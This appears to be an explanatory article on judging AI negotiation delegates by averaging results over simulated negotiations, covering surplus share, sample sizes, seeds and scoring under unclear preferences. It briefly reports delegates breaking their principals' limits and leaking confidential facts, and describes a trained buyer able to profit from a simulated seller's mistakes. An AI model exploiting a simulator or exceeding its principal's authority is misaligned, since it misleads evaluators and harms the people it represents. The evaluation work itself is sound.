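# Evaluating an AI negotiator's policy by replaying it against simulated counterparts

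## What it means to judge a negotiator's policy instead of one deal

In automated negotiation, a computer program makes and answers offers for at least one side. Older programs exchanged only numbers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also produce arguments in ordinary sentences, and people have begun to use them to haggle over refunds, bills and second-hand goods. The obvious way to judge such a program is by the deal it reached. The alternative is to run it through many negotiations against simulated opponents and estimate from the results how well its policy, or way of deciding, does on average.

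The program is the delegate, and the person or organisation it bargains for is the principal, a term from agency law. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) says that a principal hands over authority to bind the principal, private information, and a stake in the result. The other side is the counterpart, which may be a person, a firm or another program.

The delegate's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next move from what it has seen so far. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the history of offers and messages, the delegate's private facts (such as the most it may pay) and its current beliefs about the counterpart. The function returns an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, together with a message. In a simple program this function is written out explicitly, but in a language model the trained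 model and its instructions determine it jointly, so changing the instructions can change the policy. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of delegates that schedule meetings and buy goods, GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a buyer when it was instructed to consult every source and push for the best result.

### The terms of a bargain

Suppose a delegate is buying a used van for a principal who could get much the same van from a dealer for $10,000. The dealer's van is the principal's outside option, meaning what the principal can fall back on if the talks fail. A side's reservation value is the worst terms it would still accept given its outside option, so the principal's is a price of $10,000. The seller's is $8,000, because a garage has offered that much.

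Any price from $8,000 to $10,000 leaves neither side worse off than walking away. This $2,000 range is the zone of agreement, and it changes with each side's outside option. If the dealer cut the price to $9,500, the zone would shrink to $1,500, and a deal at $9,700 that looked acceptable the day before would be worse for the buyer than no deal. If the garage had offered the seller $10,500, the zone would be empty, and the right result would be to leave without the van.

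Surplus share locates the price within the zone. For a buyer it is

surplus share = (buyer's reservation value − price) ÷ (buyer's reservation value − seller's reservation value)

and for a seller the numerator becomes the price minus the seller's reservation value. At $9,700 the buyer's share is 300 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15. A share of 1 means that the delegate captured the whole zone, 0 means a deal exactly at the principal's limit, and a negative share means that the delegate broke the limit. Dividing by the width of the zone puts a van and a bicycle on the same scale. It also throws away the stakes: 0.15 of the van's zone is $300, and 0.15 of a bicycle's might be $3.

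When the zone is empty, the formula's denominator turns negative, so a bad deal would get a good score. Zhang and colleagues treat these cases separately and count any agreement in them as an error. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead take the absolute value of the denominator. They train a buyer by trial and error with surplus share as the reward, so a deal in an empty zone gets a negative reward, while walking away gets zero.

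Both versions require the evaluator to know the buyer's and seller's limits. A real buyer seldom learns the lowest price the seller would have accepted. In a simulation, the evaluator sets both limits, which is a large part of simulation's practical appeal.

### Why one deal is weak evidence

Suppose the delegate follows policy A and pays $9,700. Another policy, B, would have paid the same seller $9,000, for a share of 0.50. B is better on this deal, but the principal would never find out, because only one of the two negotiations took place. Now suppose the seller was one of four equally likely kinds, all of whom would accept $8,000 but bargain differently.

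| Seller | Policy A: price (share) | Policy B: price (share) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $9,700 (0.15) | $9,000 (0.50) |
| 2 | $8,800 (0.60) | $9,400 (0.30) |
| 3 | $8,600 (0.70) | $9,600 (0.20) |
| 4 | no deal (0) | $9,600 (0.20) |
| Average share | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Policy A does about $125 better per negotiation than policy B, averaged over these four sellers. But B does better against two of them, so someone who compared the policies on one randomly chosen seller would wrongly choose B half the time.

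Something similar happens with real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees an AI delegate each and had the delegates trade the employees' belongings in four parallel copies of the same market. In two of the copies, each delegate was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. An Opus delegate sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku delegate sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one of these two markets and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. That is still worth having when the median price is $12, but the $27 difference on the bike overstates the average advantage about sevenfold.

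The employees could not see the difference from their own results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the bundle Opus got them and 11 preferred the one from Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Their ratings of fairness were nearly identical, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

People tend to judge by results even when they have better information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions along with the odds the decision maker faced. One case was a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 on average when the patient lived and at −0.05 when the patient died, although the decision and the odds were the same. Baron and Hershey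 quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that a decision "is therefore a bet" and should be judged by the stakes and the odds.

They also concede that when a judge cannot tell what the decision maker knew, a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision, and sometimes the only evidence. A principal with one closed deal and no other records is more or less in that position, but an evaluator who can run the delegate again can gather more evidence.

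A single negotiation is enough to answer some questions. If the delegate paid $10,500 for the van, it broke its limit, however good its average results are. Liu's benchmark checks each negotiation for such breaches, including agreements the principal had not authorised and leaks of confidential facts. Across 17 language models, 48% of the agreements contained at least one breach. But a single log cannot show how well the delegate bargains in general.

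Microsoft's benchmark offers a different remedy. Its designers write that the outcome alone "conflates skill with luck", since a delegate that accepts the first offer will look good whenever the counterpart happens to open generously. They therefore add a process score, which compares each of the delegate's moves with what a fixed "reasonable" policy would do in the same position. This score catches careless delegates such as GPT-4.1, which had both a poor process and a poor result in 95% of the buying tasks. But it depends on the designers' idea of a sensible move, so a delegate with an unusual and better strategy would score lower. In about 90% of the buying tasks, the three other models followed a respectable process and still got poor terms. Averaging results over many negotiations requires no assumption about what good bargaining looks like, though it does require assumptions about which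 counterparts the delegate will meet.

### The expected outcome

The quantity to estimate is the policy's expected outcome:

J(policy) = the average of u(outcome) over scenarios, counterparts and chance

Here u is the principal's utility, a number measuring how much the principal values a result. For the van, it could be the dollars saved or the share of the surplus. If there is no deal, u is zero because the principal is left with the outside option and gains nothing over it.

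A scenario is everything set before the first offer: the issues, each side's limits, the deadline and who opens. The average covers many scenarios because a policy that does well with a wide zone and ten rounds may do badly with a narrow zone and three rounds. It also covers different counterparts, because sellers bargain differently, and it weights each combination of scenario and counterpart by how likely the delegate is to meet it. Finally, it covers chance variation. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same delegate facing the same seller may close at $9,000 once and at $9,200 the next time. A run is one complete simulated negotiation of one scenario. The evaluator estimates J by averaging scores over runs, and needs more runs when the scores vary more widely.

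The van example has one scenario, four counterparts weighted one quarter each, and no randomness, so J is 0.36 for A and 0.30 for B. This ranking depends on the weights as well as the scores. If half of all sellers were of the fourth kind and the rest were split evenly among the other three, A would drop to 0.24 and B to 0.27, so B would rank higher even though neither policy had changed.

Zhang and colleagues state the delegate's goal in the same form, as expected utility against a fixed distribution of scenarios and a fixed counterpart policy. They then split it in two:

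expected utility = probability of a deal × average utility when there is a deal

Policy A closes three negotiations in four at an average share of 0.48, which gives an average of 0.36 per negotiation (0.75 × 0.48). Policy B always closes, at an average share of 0.30. Looking at only the closing rate or only the average share per deal would mislead. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests language models at running an online business, counts failed talks with suppliers as zero for this reason. If the average covered only completed deals, a negotiator could make one excellent deal, abandon every other negotiation and still score highest.

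Looking only at the deal rate is the more common mistake, and it can miss large differences in how much of the surplus a negotiator wins. Zhang and colleagues put 13 language models through 1,800 runs each, with the same limits, hidden counterpart traits and opening side for every model. Where a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%, but their average surplus shares were 0.52 and 0.69, respectively.

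A negotiator's average result, even when measured correctly, is specific to the counterparts it faced. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people and language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) play the same chip-trading game in groups of three. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and groups of language models achieved 62%. GPT-4o made cautious, generous proposals that other copies usually accepted, while people proposed more even splits and were refused more often. No group mixed people with models, so the similar percentages don't show how either would do against the other. Because their styles differ so much, there is little reason to expect similar results in mixed groups.

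### Replaying a transcript and rerunning a negotiation

"Replay" can mean two things, and only one of them yields an estimate of J. An evaluator might feed the seller's lines from an old negotiation transcript to a new delegate. This works until the new delegate says something the old one did not. Suppose the old delegate offered $9,500 and the seller answered, "We're close, make it $9,700." If the new delegate offers $8,500, that answer no longer makes sense, and the recording has no other reply to use.

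Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, measured the damage in a neighbouring field, coding agents that write software under a user's direction. They replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents. One simulated user they tested could choose when to send each recorded message but could not change the content or order. In 96% of its replays it turned passive at least once, accepting whatever the agent had done or telling it to carry on. Another simulated user, which worked from the original user's aims and the conditions under which that user had objected, did so in 6%.

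The passivity affected the verdict. Kim and colleagues ran each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them won 56% of the comparisons with the transcript-bound simulator, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance, and 66% with the simulator built on aims. Passivity probably distorts evaluations of bargaining more than evaluations of coding, because nearly every line in a negotiation responds to the previous offer.

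To rerun the negotiation, the evaluator starts again from the same scenario with a counterpart that reacts to what the delegate does. Anthropic could run its market four times because programs represented both sides. A person cannot return with no memory of the first round, so the evaluator needs a simulator when the original counterpart was a person.

A reacting counterpart also allows experiments that can't be run on a transcript. Liu wrote a careful rule-based delegate that never reveals its principal's limit and ran it against a counterpart that follows fixed rules. The delegate averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best that a delegate faithful to its instructions could achieve. Liu then added one sentence stating the limit, changed nothing else in the strategy, and reran the same scenarios. The average fell to 0.00 because every agreement was now exactly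 at the limit.

That result follows from a rule Liu wrote, under which a counterpart that learns the limit offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. Liu notes that current language models playing the counterpart bargain less aggressively and often fail to use a limit they know. The first question about any rerun is therefore whether the simulated counterpart is realistic. The recording alone can't answer this because it doesn't establish the correct reply to an agent that acts differently, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*.

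The test may also reward behaviour that works only on the simulator. Liu, Chen and colleagues guarded against one form of this while training their buyer. A language model playing the seller can mistakenly accept a price below its own costs, so their software intercepts any such reply before the buyer can profit from it. Without that check, a simulated van seller with an $8,000 limit might accept $5,000. The delegate would then earn a surplus share of 2.5 for a tactic that would fail against a seller who remembers the garage's offer.

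## Running the simulations and estimating the expected outcome

To estimate the expected outcome, the evaluator fixes the delegate's policy, draws a scenario and a counterpart, lets the two sides negotiate until they agree or break off talks, and scores the result. The evaluator repeats this a few hundred times and calculates the average score, with an interval for how much chance could have shifted it. The steps are simple, but an evaluator can easily change the policy by accident or count the same evidence twice.

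### Freezing the policy

The average describes a policy only if the policy stays the same in every run. For a language-model delegate, this means fixing the model version, the instructions, the tools, anything it remembers from earlier negotiations, and the sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks its words. Tools are easy to overlook, but if the van buyer looks up dealer prices on the live web, it may bargain with different information on Tuesday than on Monday. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives its agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining variation comes from the model.

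If there is a time limit, the hardware can affect the results too. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) reports that in a simulated freight market, the model deepseek-r1:70b won business in only 2.5% of negotiations because its replies, generated on a single-GPU workstation, ran into a 90-second limit. The same model might have done much better on a faster machine.

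The main sampling setting is temperature. At 0 the model always picks the word it rates most likely, and at higher values it sometimes picks others. The safest choice for testing is the temperature at which the principal will use the delegate. Zhang and colleagues tested at 0, which promises less variation, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. A delegate that accepts $9,400 for the van 60% of the time at its normal setting might accept every time at 0, which would be a different policy with a different expected outcome. The difference can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 attempts at coding tasks, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at 0, though Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and 0.

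### From a scenario to a score

How the evaluator draws scenarios determines which skills the test can measure. In *NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played both the buyer and the seller of a laptop. For each negotiation, the software drew an asking price between $900 and $1,400 and put the seller's floor $100 to $300 below it. It then drew a buyer's budget at least $50 above the floor and at least $50 below the asking price. The zone of agreement is therefore always $50 to $250 wide, so this test can't detect a buyer that fails to walk away when it should.

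Their score also differs from the surplus share defined earlier, although it has the same name. It is a share of the distance between the seller's floor and the asking price, and doesn't take the buyer's budget into account. With an asking price of $1,200, a floor of $1,000 and a budget of $1,100, a buyer who pays the full $1,100 gains no surplus but still scores 0.50.

A run ends when one side accepts, one side walks away or the deadline passes. The deadline can change the results considerably. When Mangla and colleagues allowed 20 turns, every negotiation ended in a deal. When they allowed 10, every version of their experiment had some negotiations that failed.

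If one role is easier than the other, a comparison is fair only when each policy plays both. Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2012), in *Genius*, ran tournaments between negotiating programs that students had written. In one scenario, Britain and Zimbabwe negotiate over a tobacco treaty. The same 14 programs averaged 302 points as Britain and −414 as Zimbabwe, so a program that played only Zimbabwe would look much worse than one that played only Britain. In a larger tournament, each of 51 programs played against all 51, including a copy of itself, in both roles, for a total of 51 × 51 × 2 = 5,202 runs. Each policy also needs to be tested both making the opening offer and responding to it, since the first price can influence the rest of the talks. But a delegate that will only buy vans needs testing only as a buyer, because the average should reflect the negotiations it will face.

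### How many runs are enough

Once the scores are in, the evaluator reports their average and a 95% interval:

standard error = s ÷ √n

95% interval = average ± 1.96 × standard error

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of their spread. If s is 0.30, then 100 runs give a standard error of 0.03 and an interval of about ±0.06. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs. A standard deviation of 0.30 is realistic for surplus share. Zhang and colleagues report intervals of about ±0.014 from the 1,200 runs per model in which a deal was possible, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.25.

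Bargaining scores are often lopsided, with a cluster of zeros from failed talks. Miller still considers the formula adequate when there are many independent scores. With few runs, an evaluator can instead use a bootstrap, drawing thousands of new samples from the observed scores with replacement and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the samples' averages.

Evaluators usually want to know whether one policy is better than another, and that takes more runs than measuring one policy to the same precision. Suppose a difference of 0.05 in average surplus share would matter to the principal. The standard design accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and demands an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.05 (the power). If the two policies face separately drawn scenarios, the number of runs for each is

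n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²

where δ is the difference to detect. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 makes it do so 80% of the time. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. With s = 0.30 and δ = 0.05, n is about 565 runs per policy.

A paired comparison needs fewer. Both policies face the same scenarios, the same counterparts and the same random seeds, and the evaluator analyses the difference between their scores in each pair. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so reusing it reproduces the same sequence of "random" draws. If one scenario has a stubborn seller and three rounds, both policies suffer, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared bad luck. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

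n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² × (1 − ρ) ÷ δ²

With ρ = 0.6, about 226 runs per policy are enough.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives comparable figures for a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between two typical models, and a paired one about 8. Pairing and averaging over repeated attempts together reduce the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

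But pairing helps only if the same scenarios are hard for both policies. In the van example, policies A and B did well against different sellers. The correlation between their results across the four sellers is about −0.28, so pairing would make the comparison slightly less precise. Wang found that language models tend to do poorly on the same questions, but policies with very different bargaining styles may do poorly in different scenarios. It is therefore worth measuring the correlation in a small pilot before choosing n.

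### What seeds cannot fix

When the counterpart is a rule-based program, a seed can fix its limits, its opening price and the random part of its replies. The software needs a separate set of random numbers for each round. Otherwise, one extra offer from policy B would shift every later draw, and the two runs would no longer use the same random numbers in each round.

Seeds control much less of the variation when either side is a language model running on a provider's servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a method for tracing an AI agent's failure to a particular step, notes that the output of hosted models varies even at temperature 0, and that some current models may not accept a temperature setting at all. Thinking Machines, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), explains that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size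 slightly affects the arithmetic inside the model, so the same request can produce different words at different times.

These small differences can add up. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ten runs of one agent on the same tasks at temperature 0 gave success rates from 18.2% to 21.4%. In a negotiation, a different phrase in the second round may lead to a different price in the sixth. The paired comparison is still valid because both policies face the same scenarios, but their results will be less correlated, so the evaluator will need more runs. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed does replay exactly. That is useful for finding bugs, but replaying one negotiation exactly doesn't show how the policy performs on average.

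### Reruns and new scenarios

Suppose an evaluator draws ten scenarios and runs each 100 times. Entering n = 1,000 in the formula gives an interval of ±0.02, which is far too narrow. The 100 runs of one scenario share the same limits and deadline, so they are good evidence about that scenario and weak evidence about others. With m scenarios and K runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between scenarios + variance within a scenario ÷ K) ÷ m

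If s is 0.30, the total variance is 0.09. Suppose 0.06 of this comes from differences between scenarios and 0.03 from chance within them. The standard error for the ten scenarios is then 0.078, and the interval is about ±0.15, eight times as wide as the naive one. Rerunning the same scenarios would barely narrow the interval, no matter how many reruns were added.

The student tournaments illustrate the risk. Lin and colleagues ran all 5,202 negotiations of their large tournament on a single scenario, in which an employer and a job candidate negotiate a contract. After the students revised their programs, 64.4% of these negotiations ended in full agreement. When Lin and colleagues moved the same programs to the tobacco treaty, which the students had not seen, the rate fell to 32.3%. The treaty may be a harder problem, but more runs of the job negotiation would not have revealed the drop.

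The correct calculation first averages the runs of each scenario, then computes the standard error from those averages. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored this grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements the paired and grouped calculations using established methods.

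Rerunning can still be worthwhile. Miller's general formula for a paired comparison is

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) ÷ K) ÷ δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two policies' variances within a scenario. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the true gap between the policies varies from one scenario to the next. In the running example σ_A² and σ_B² are 0.03 each, and a correlation of 0.6 between single runs implies that ω² is 0.012. To detect a difference of 0.05, the evaluator then needs roughly these numbers:

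| Runs per scenario (K) | Scenarios needed (m) | Total runs per policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 226 | 226 |
| 2 | 132 | 264 |
| 5 | 75 | 375 |
| 10 | 57 | 570 |

If software can generate scenarios for free, running each one once uses a budget most efficiently. Reruns make sense when scenarios are scarce, for instance because experts write them by hand. The same reasoning applies to counterparts, since a thousand runs against six simulated sellers measure performance against those six quite precisely but are weak evidence of performance against a seventh.

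### Branching from a chosen turn

Comparing whole negotiations can show that one policy is better, but not which moves made it better. To find those moves, the evaluator can branch the simulation by returning to a chosen turn, changing one decision, and running the negotiation many times from there. The evaluator then compares the results with continuations of the original decision.

Suppose the van seller came down to $9,400 and the delegate accepted, which gave it a surplus share of 0.30. The evaluator restores the negotiation to that turn, has the delegate offer $9,000 instead, and runs 100 continuations. If 80 of them close at an average of $9,100 and the other 20 break down, the average share is 0.36 (0.80 × 0.45). Countering was therefore worth about 0.06 more than accepting, provided the delegate follows its usual policy from then on.

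Restoring the turn means restoring everything that could affect what follows: the messages so far, the clock, both sides' private information and any memory or internal state. *Causal Agent Replay* does this by recording every random input, including each language model output, so the software can reconstruct the state exactly. It also measures how often a replayed model takes the same action as before.

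The calculation above used a seller who would accept $8,000, but the delegate didn't know that. A seller with a floor of $9,300 might have behaved identically up to that turn and then walked away from the $9,000 offer. Restarting with only the original seller therefore reintroduces the outcome bias that averaging was supposed to remove. To judge whether countering was a good decision, the evaluator should restart with a range of sellers who fit the conversation so far, weighted by how likely each one is.

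### Many comparisons, and policies that remember

Nine policies make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, they should still expect about two "significant" differences. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues had 36 pairs in each market condition and role, and used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies were equal) from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014, the next below 0.05 ÷ 35, and so on until one fails. Requiring a pair to pass the strictest threshold raises the number of paired runs needed in the example from 226 to about 470.

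They test whether the median difference between two policies is zero, which suits skewed data but is slightly different from testing which policy has the higher expected outcome. For example, if a policy does better than another by 0.05 in nine runs and worse by 0.60 in the tenth, its median difference is positive even though its average outcome is lower.

If someone tries 50 versions of a delegate's instructions and reports the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because the winning version was probably lucky as well as good. Running that version again on new scenarios gives an unbiased estimate.

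A delegate that learns from each negotiation is harder to evaluate because it doesn't have a single fixed policy. In the laptop experiment, a language-model coach read each transcript and added a piece of strategy to the instructions of the buyer, the seller, both or neither. The buyer did best on average when it alone had a coach. But Mangla and colleagues report only 20 negotiations for each arrangement, and with coaching each negotiation depends on the ones before it, so one bad early lesson could affect all the later ones. Even 20 independent runs with a standard deviation of 0.30 would give an interval of ±0.13.

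One solution is to wipe the memory before every run, which measures how the delegate performs before it has any experience. The other is to treat a whole sequence of negotiations as one observation and repeat the sequence many times, each time with an empty memory and new scenarios. This requires far more simulated negotiations, but it is the relevant test for a principal who will use the same delegate for months. One version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark links negotiations this way, carrying the delegate's cash and beliefs from one to the next.

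### Platforms for running the tests

GENIUS, a negotiation platform built by Lin and colleagues, has supported the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition since 2010. It fixes the issues and their possible values, each side's private utility function, the rules for exchanging offers, and the deadline. Each negotiating program has access only to its own side's utility function, but the evaluator has both and can calculate how close a deal came to the best available. The platform also stores scenarios and past competitors, so researchers can test new programs against old ones.

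The first competition shows why a variety of scenarios is useful. Seven programs competed in three scenarios. Agent K scored well in all three and won overall, although it came first in only one, a holiday-planning problem with 188,160 possible outcomes. Most of its rivals had trouble with a problem that large.

GENIUS assumes that each side's preferences stay fixed throughout the negotiation. *NegMAS*, by Mohammad, Nakadai and Greenwald, drops that assumption. On its platform, a program can represent a factory that negotiates with several suppliers and customers at once, so the value of a steel contract depends on whether a sale goes through elsewhere. NegMAS can also run GENIUS programs, either through a link to the original Java software or as Python versions, but these programs are still designed for fixed preferences.

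The tournament function in NegMAS automates much of the procedure above. It runs every competitor in every scenario and can swap the utility functions between the two sides. If given a fixed list of opponents, it scores only the competitors. The evaluator still has to check the settings, because the default is one run per combination of programs and scenario, and a negotiator's name reveals its type unless the evaluator turns this off. The final ranking can use the mean, median, minimum or maximum score, but only the mean estimates the expected outcome.

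NegotiationGym is built for language models. A settings file specifies each side's role, instructions, private limits and utility function, along with the rule for ending the talks. An evaluator can therefore quickly set up a natural-language negotiation over a laptop or a bike. But the counterpart's decision rule is hidden inside a language model, so the evaluator can't calculate how well a perfect negotiator would have done. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their 1,800 seeded runs per model by using written rules to set the counterpart's prices and a language model only for the wording.

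### Sampling error and simulator error

All the formulas above describe sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of runs. They assume that the simulator is the right one. Suppose the simulated van sellers give in a little more easily than real sellers do, so that the delegate's expected surplus share is 0.05 higher in simulation than in reality. The typical size of the total error is

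√(simulator error² + s² ÷ n)

With s = 0.30, this is 0.058 after 100 runs and 0.050 after 10,000. The extra 9,900 runs shrink the interval from ±0.06 to ±0.006, which is so narrow that it almost certainly excludes the true value.

Even if the simulated sellers concede too easily, a comparison between two policies can still be accurate, because an error that adds 0.05 to both scores cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. If one policy benefits more than the other from the sellers' softness, the error doesn't cancel and the worse policy may score higher. Additional runs will then make the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice.

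## Scoring each run when the principal's wishes are incomplete

The evaluator has to decide how to score each run before averaging the scores. If price is the only issue, the score is the surplus, or zero if the negotiation fails. Scoring is harder when the principal cares about several issues and hasn't said how much each one matters.

### Price alone

Negotiators with similar deal rates can get very different prices, as the comparison of Doubao and Claude showed, and sometimes the better negotiator closes fewer deals. Liu and colleagues tested buyers against a tough simulated seller. The model they had trained to bargain reached a deal in 75% of its negotiations and GPT-5.4 in 91%, but the trained model earned more than twice as much.

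Counting deals can even pick a negotiator that would have done better by not negotiating. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances. No program met the main standard for winning, so Saitama won under a backup rule because other players had accepted the most proposals from it (9,091). Its average game score was 4.88. A program that never negotiated scored 5.56, and Oslo A, with fewer than half as many accepted proposals as Saitama, scored 6.68.

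Scenarios with no zone of agreement need a separate score. Suppose a quarter of the van sellers in a test want more than the principal's $10,000 limit. A delegate that signs with everyone has a deal rate of 100%, while a perfect one has 75%. Measuring surplus doesn't fully solve this, because walking away scores zero whether it was the right decision or a missed opportunity. While Liu and colleagues trained their buyer, its average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.83 where a deal was possible, and from −0.44 towards zero where none was. Because zero is the best possible score in the second group but a poor one in the first, Zhang and colleagues keep the two groups apart in their benchmark, TERMS-Bench. To estimate the expected outcome in dollars, the evaluator can weight each group's results by how often the delegate will meet such scenarios in practice, rather than how often they appear in the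 test.

### Several issues

With more than one issue, the usual score is a weighted sum:

utility = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + wₙ × vₙ

Each v rates the agreed terms on one issue from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights w add up to 1. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this formula for a simulated car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. One language model played both sides, with randomly drawn weights. Price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility. When the two sides wanted different options on features such as the car's model or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the car's model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. A score based on price would have left out most of the buyers' advantage.

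A weighted sum can't express every wish. If the principal needs the van by Friday or not at all, no weight on delivery captures that, so the evaluator should treat Friday as a deadline.

### When the brief leaves the weights open

Most people can't state their weights. Suppose the principal asks for a van that is cheap and arrives soon, and two policies produce these averages over the same scenarios: X gets 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery, and Y gets 0.5 and 0.6. If price has weight w and delivery has the rest, then

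X's score = 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w

Y's score = 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w

The scores are equal at w = 0.6. Y is better if price has less than 60% of the weight, and X is better if it has more.

| Weight on price | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.51 |

If the evaluator logged the full terms of every deal, they can rescore the existing runs under every weighting the brief allows. The break-even weight also has sampling error. If the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% interval for the break-even weight runs from about 48% to 72%.

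The value of the outside option also changes with the weights. Suppose the dealer's $10,000 van scores 0 on price and 1 on delivery because it is available today. At equal weights it is worth 0.50, the same as X achieves. If price has less than about 44% of the weight, the principal should buy from the dealer instead of using either policy.

Briefs also often omit how impatient the principal is, and this can change how negotiators rank. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain over supply contracts and scored the same runs with and without a penalty for delay. Without it, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash each achieved 98.7% of the largest possible joint profit. But Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45. When each extra round reduced a deal's value, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 79% and Qwen3-Max came last with 51%.

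Rescoring a run shows what a delegate's existing behaviour is worth to a principal with different wishes, but not what the delegate would do if it knew those wishes. In the same experiment, the models bargained for longer when Liang and Xu left the cost of delay out of the instructions.

### Turning a range of scores into a verdict

Suppose the principal adds that price matters at least as much as delivery, and the evaluator takes this to mean a price weight between 50% and 90%. X and Y each win in part of that range. The evaluator can choose between them in several ways, which give different answers.

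The evaluator can average each score over the plausible weights. If all the weights are equally likely, X wins by 0.58 to 0.53. Because the scores are linear in the weight, this gives the same result as assuming the average weight, 70%. Averaging suits a company whose delegate serves thousands of customers, since the company can survey them to learn how their weights vary. With a single principal, the evaluator would have to guess the probabilities, and could ask the principal for the weight instead.

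Judging by the worst case needs no probabilities and guarantees the principal a minimum score, at least on average over runs. X's lowest score is 0.50 and Y's is 0.51, so this rule favors Y. But choosing Y raises the minimum by only 0.01, and it lowers the score by 0.15 if price has 90% of the weight. The rule also depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are usually the vaguest part of the brief.

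A third method picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best available one at the same weights. X's largest regret is 0.05 and Y's is 0.15, so the method picks X. This avoids comparing X under one set of wishes with Y under another. However, the choice can depend on a policy that nobody would pick. For example, a policy Z that averages 0.40 on price and 0.96 on delivery scores 0.68 at equal weights. Adding Z raises X's largest regret to 0.18, while Y's stays at 0.15 and Z's own is 0.20, so the method now picks Y even though X and Y are unchanged.

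Finally, the evaluator can decline to rank X and Y and discard only policies that lose to another one at every allowed weight. With many issues, few policies lose everywhere, so this may leave a long list. But the evaluator can then ask the principal whether price counts for more than 60%. The principal can probably answer that, and it is easier than stating exact weights, so this is the best place to start whenever the principal is available. Otherwise, scoring by regret over a fixed list of serious candidates seems more sensible than scoring by the worst case.

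### The competitions of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition tested how well programs negotiate with incomplete information about their users' preferences. The organisers took scenarios with complete utility functions, hid the functions, and gave each program only a ranking of some of the possible deals. A program might know that its user preferred one party menu to another, but not by how much. The organisers then scored each agreement with the hidden function.

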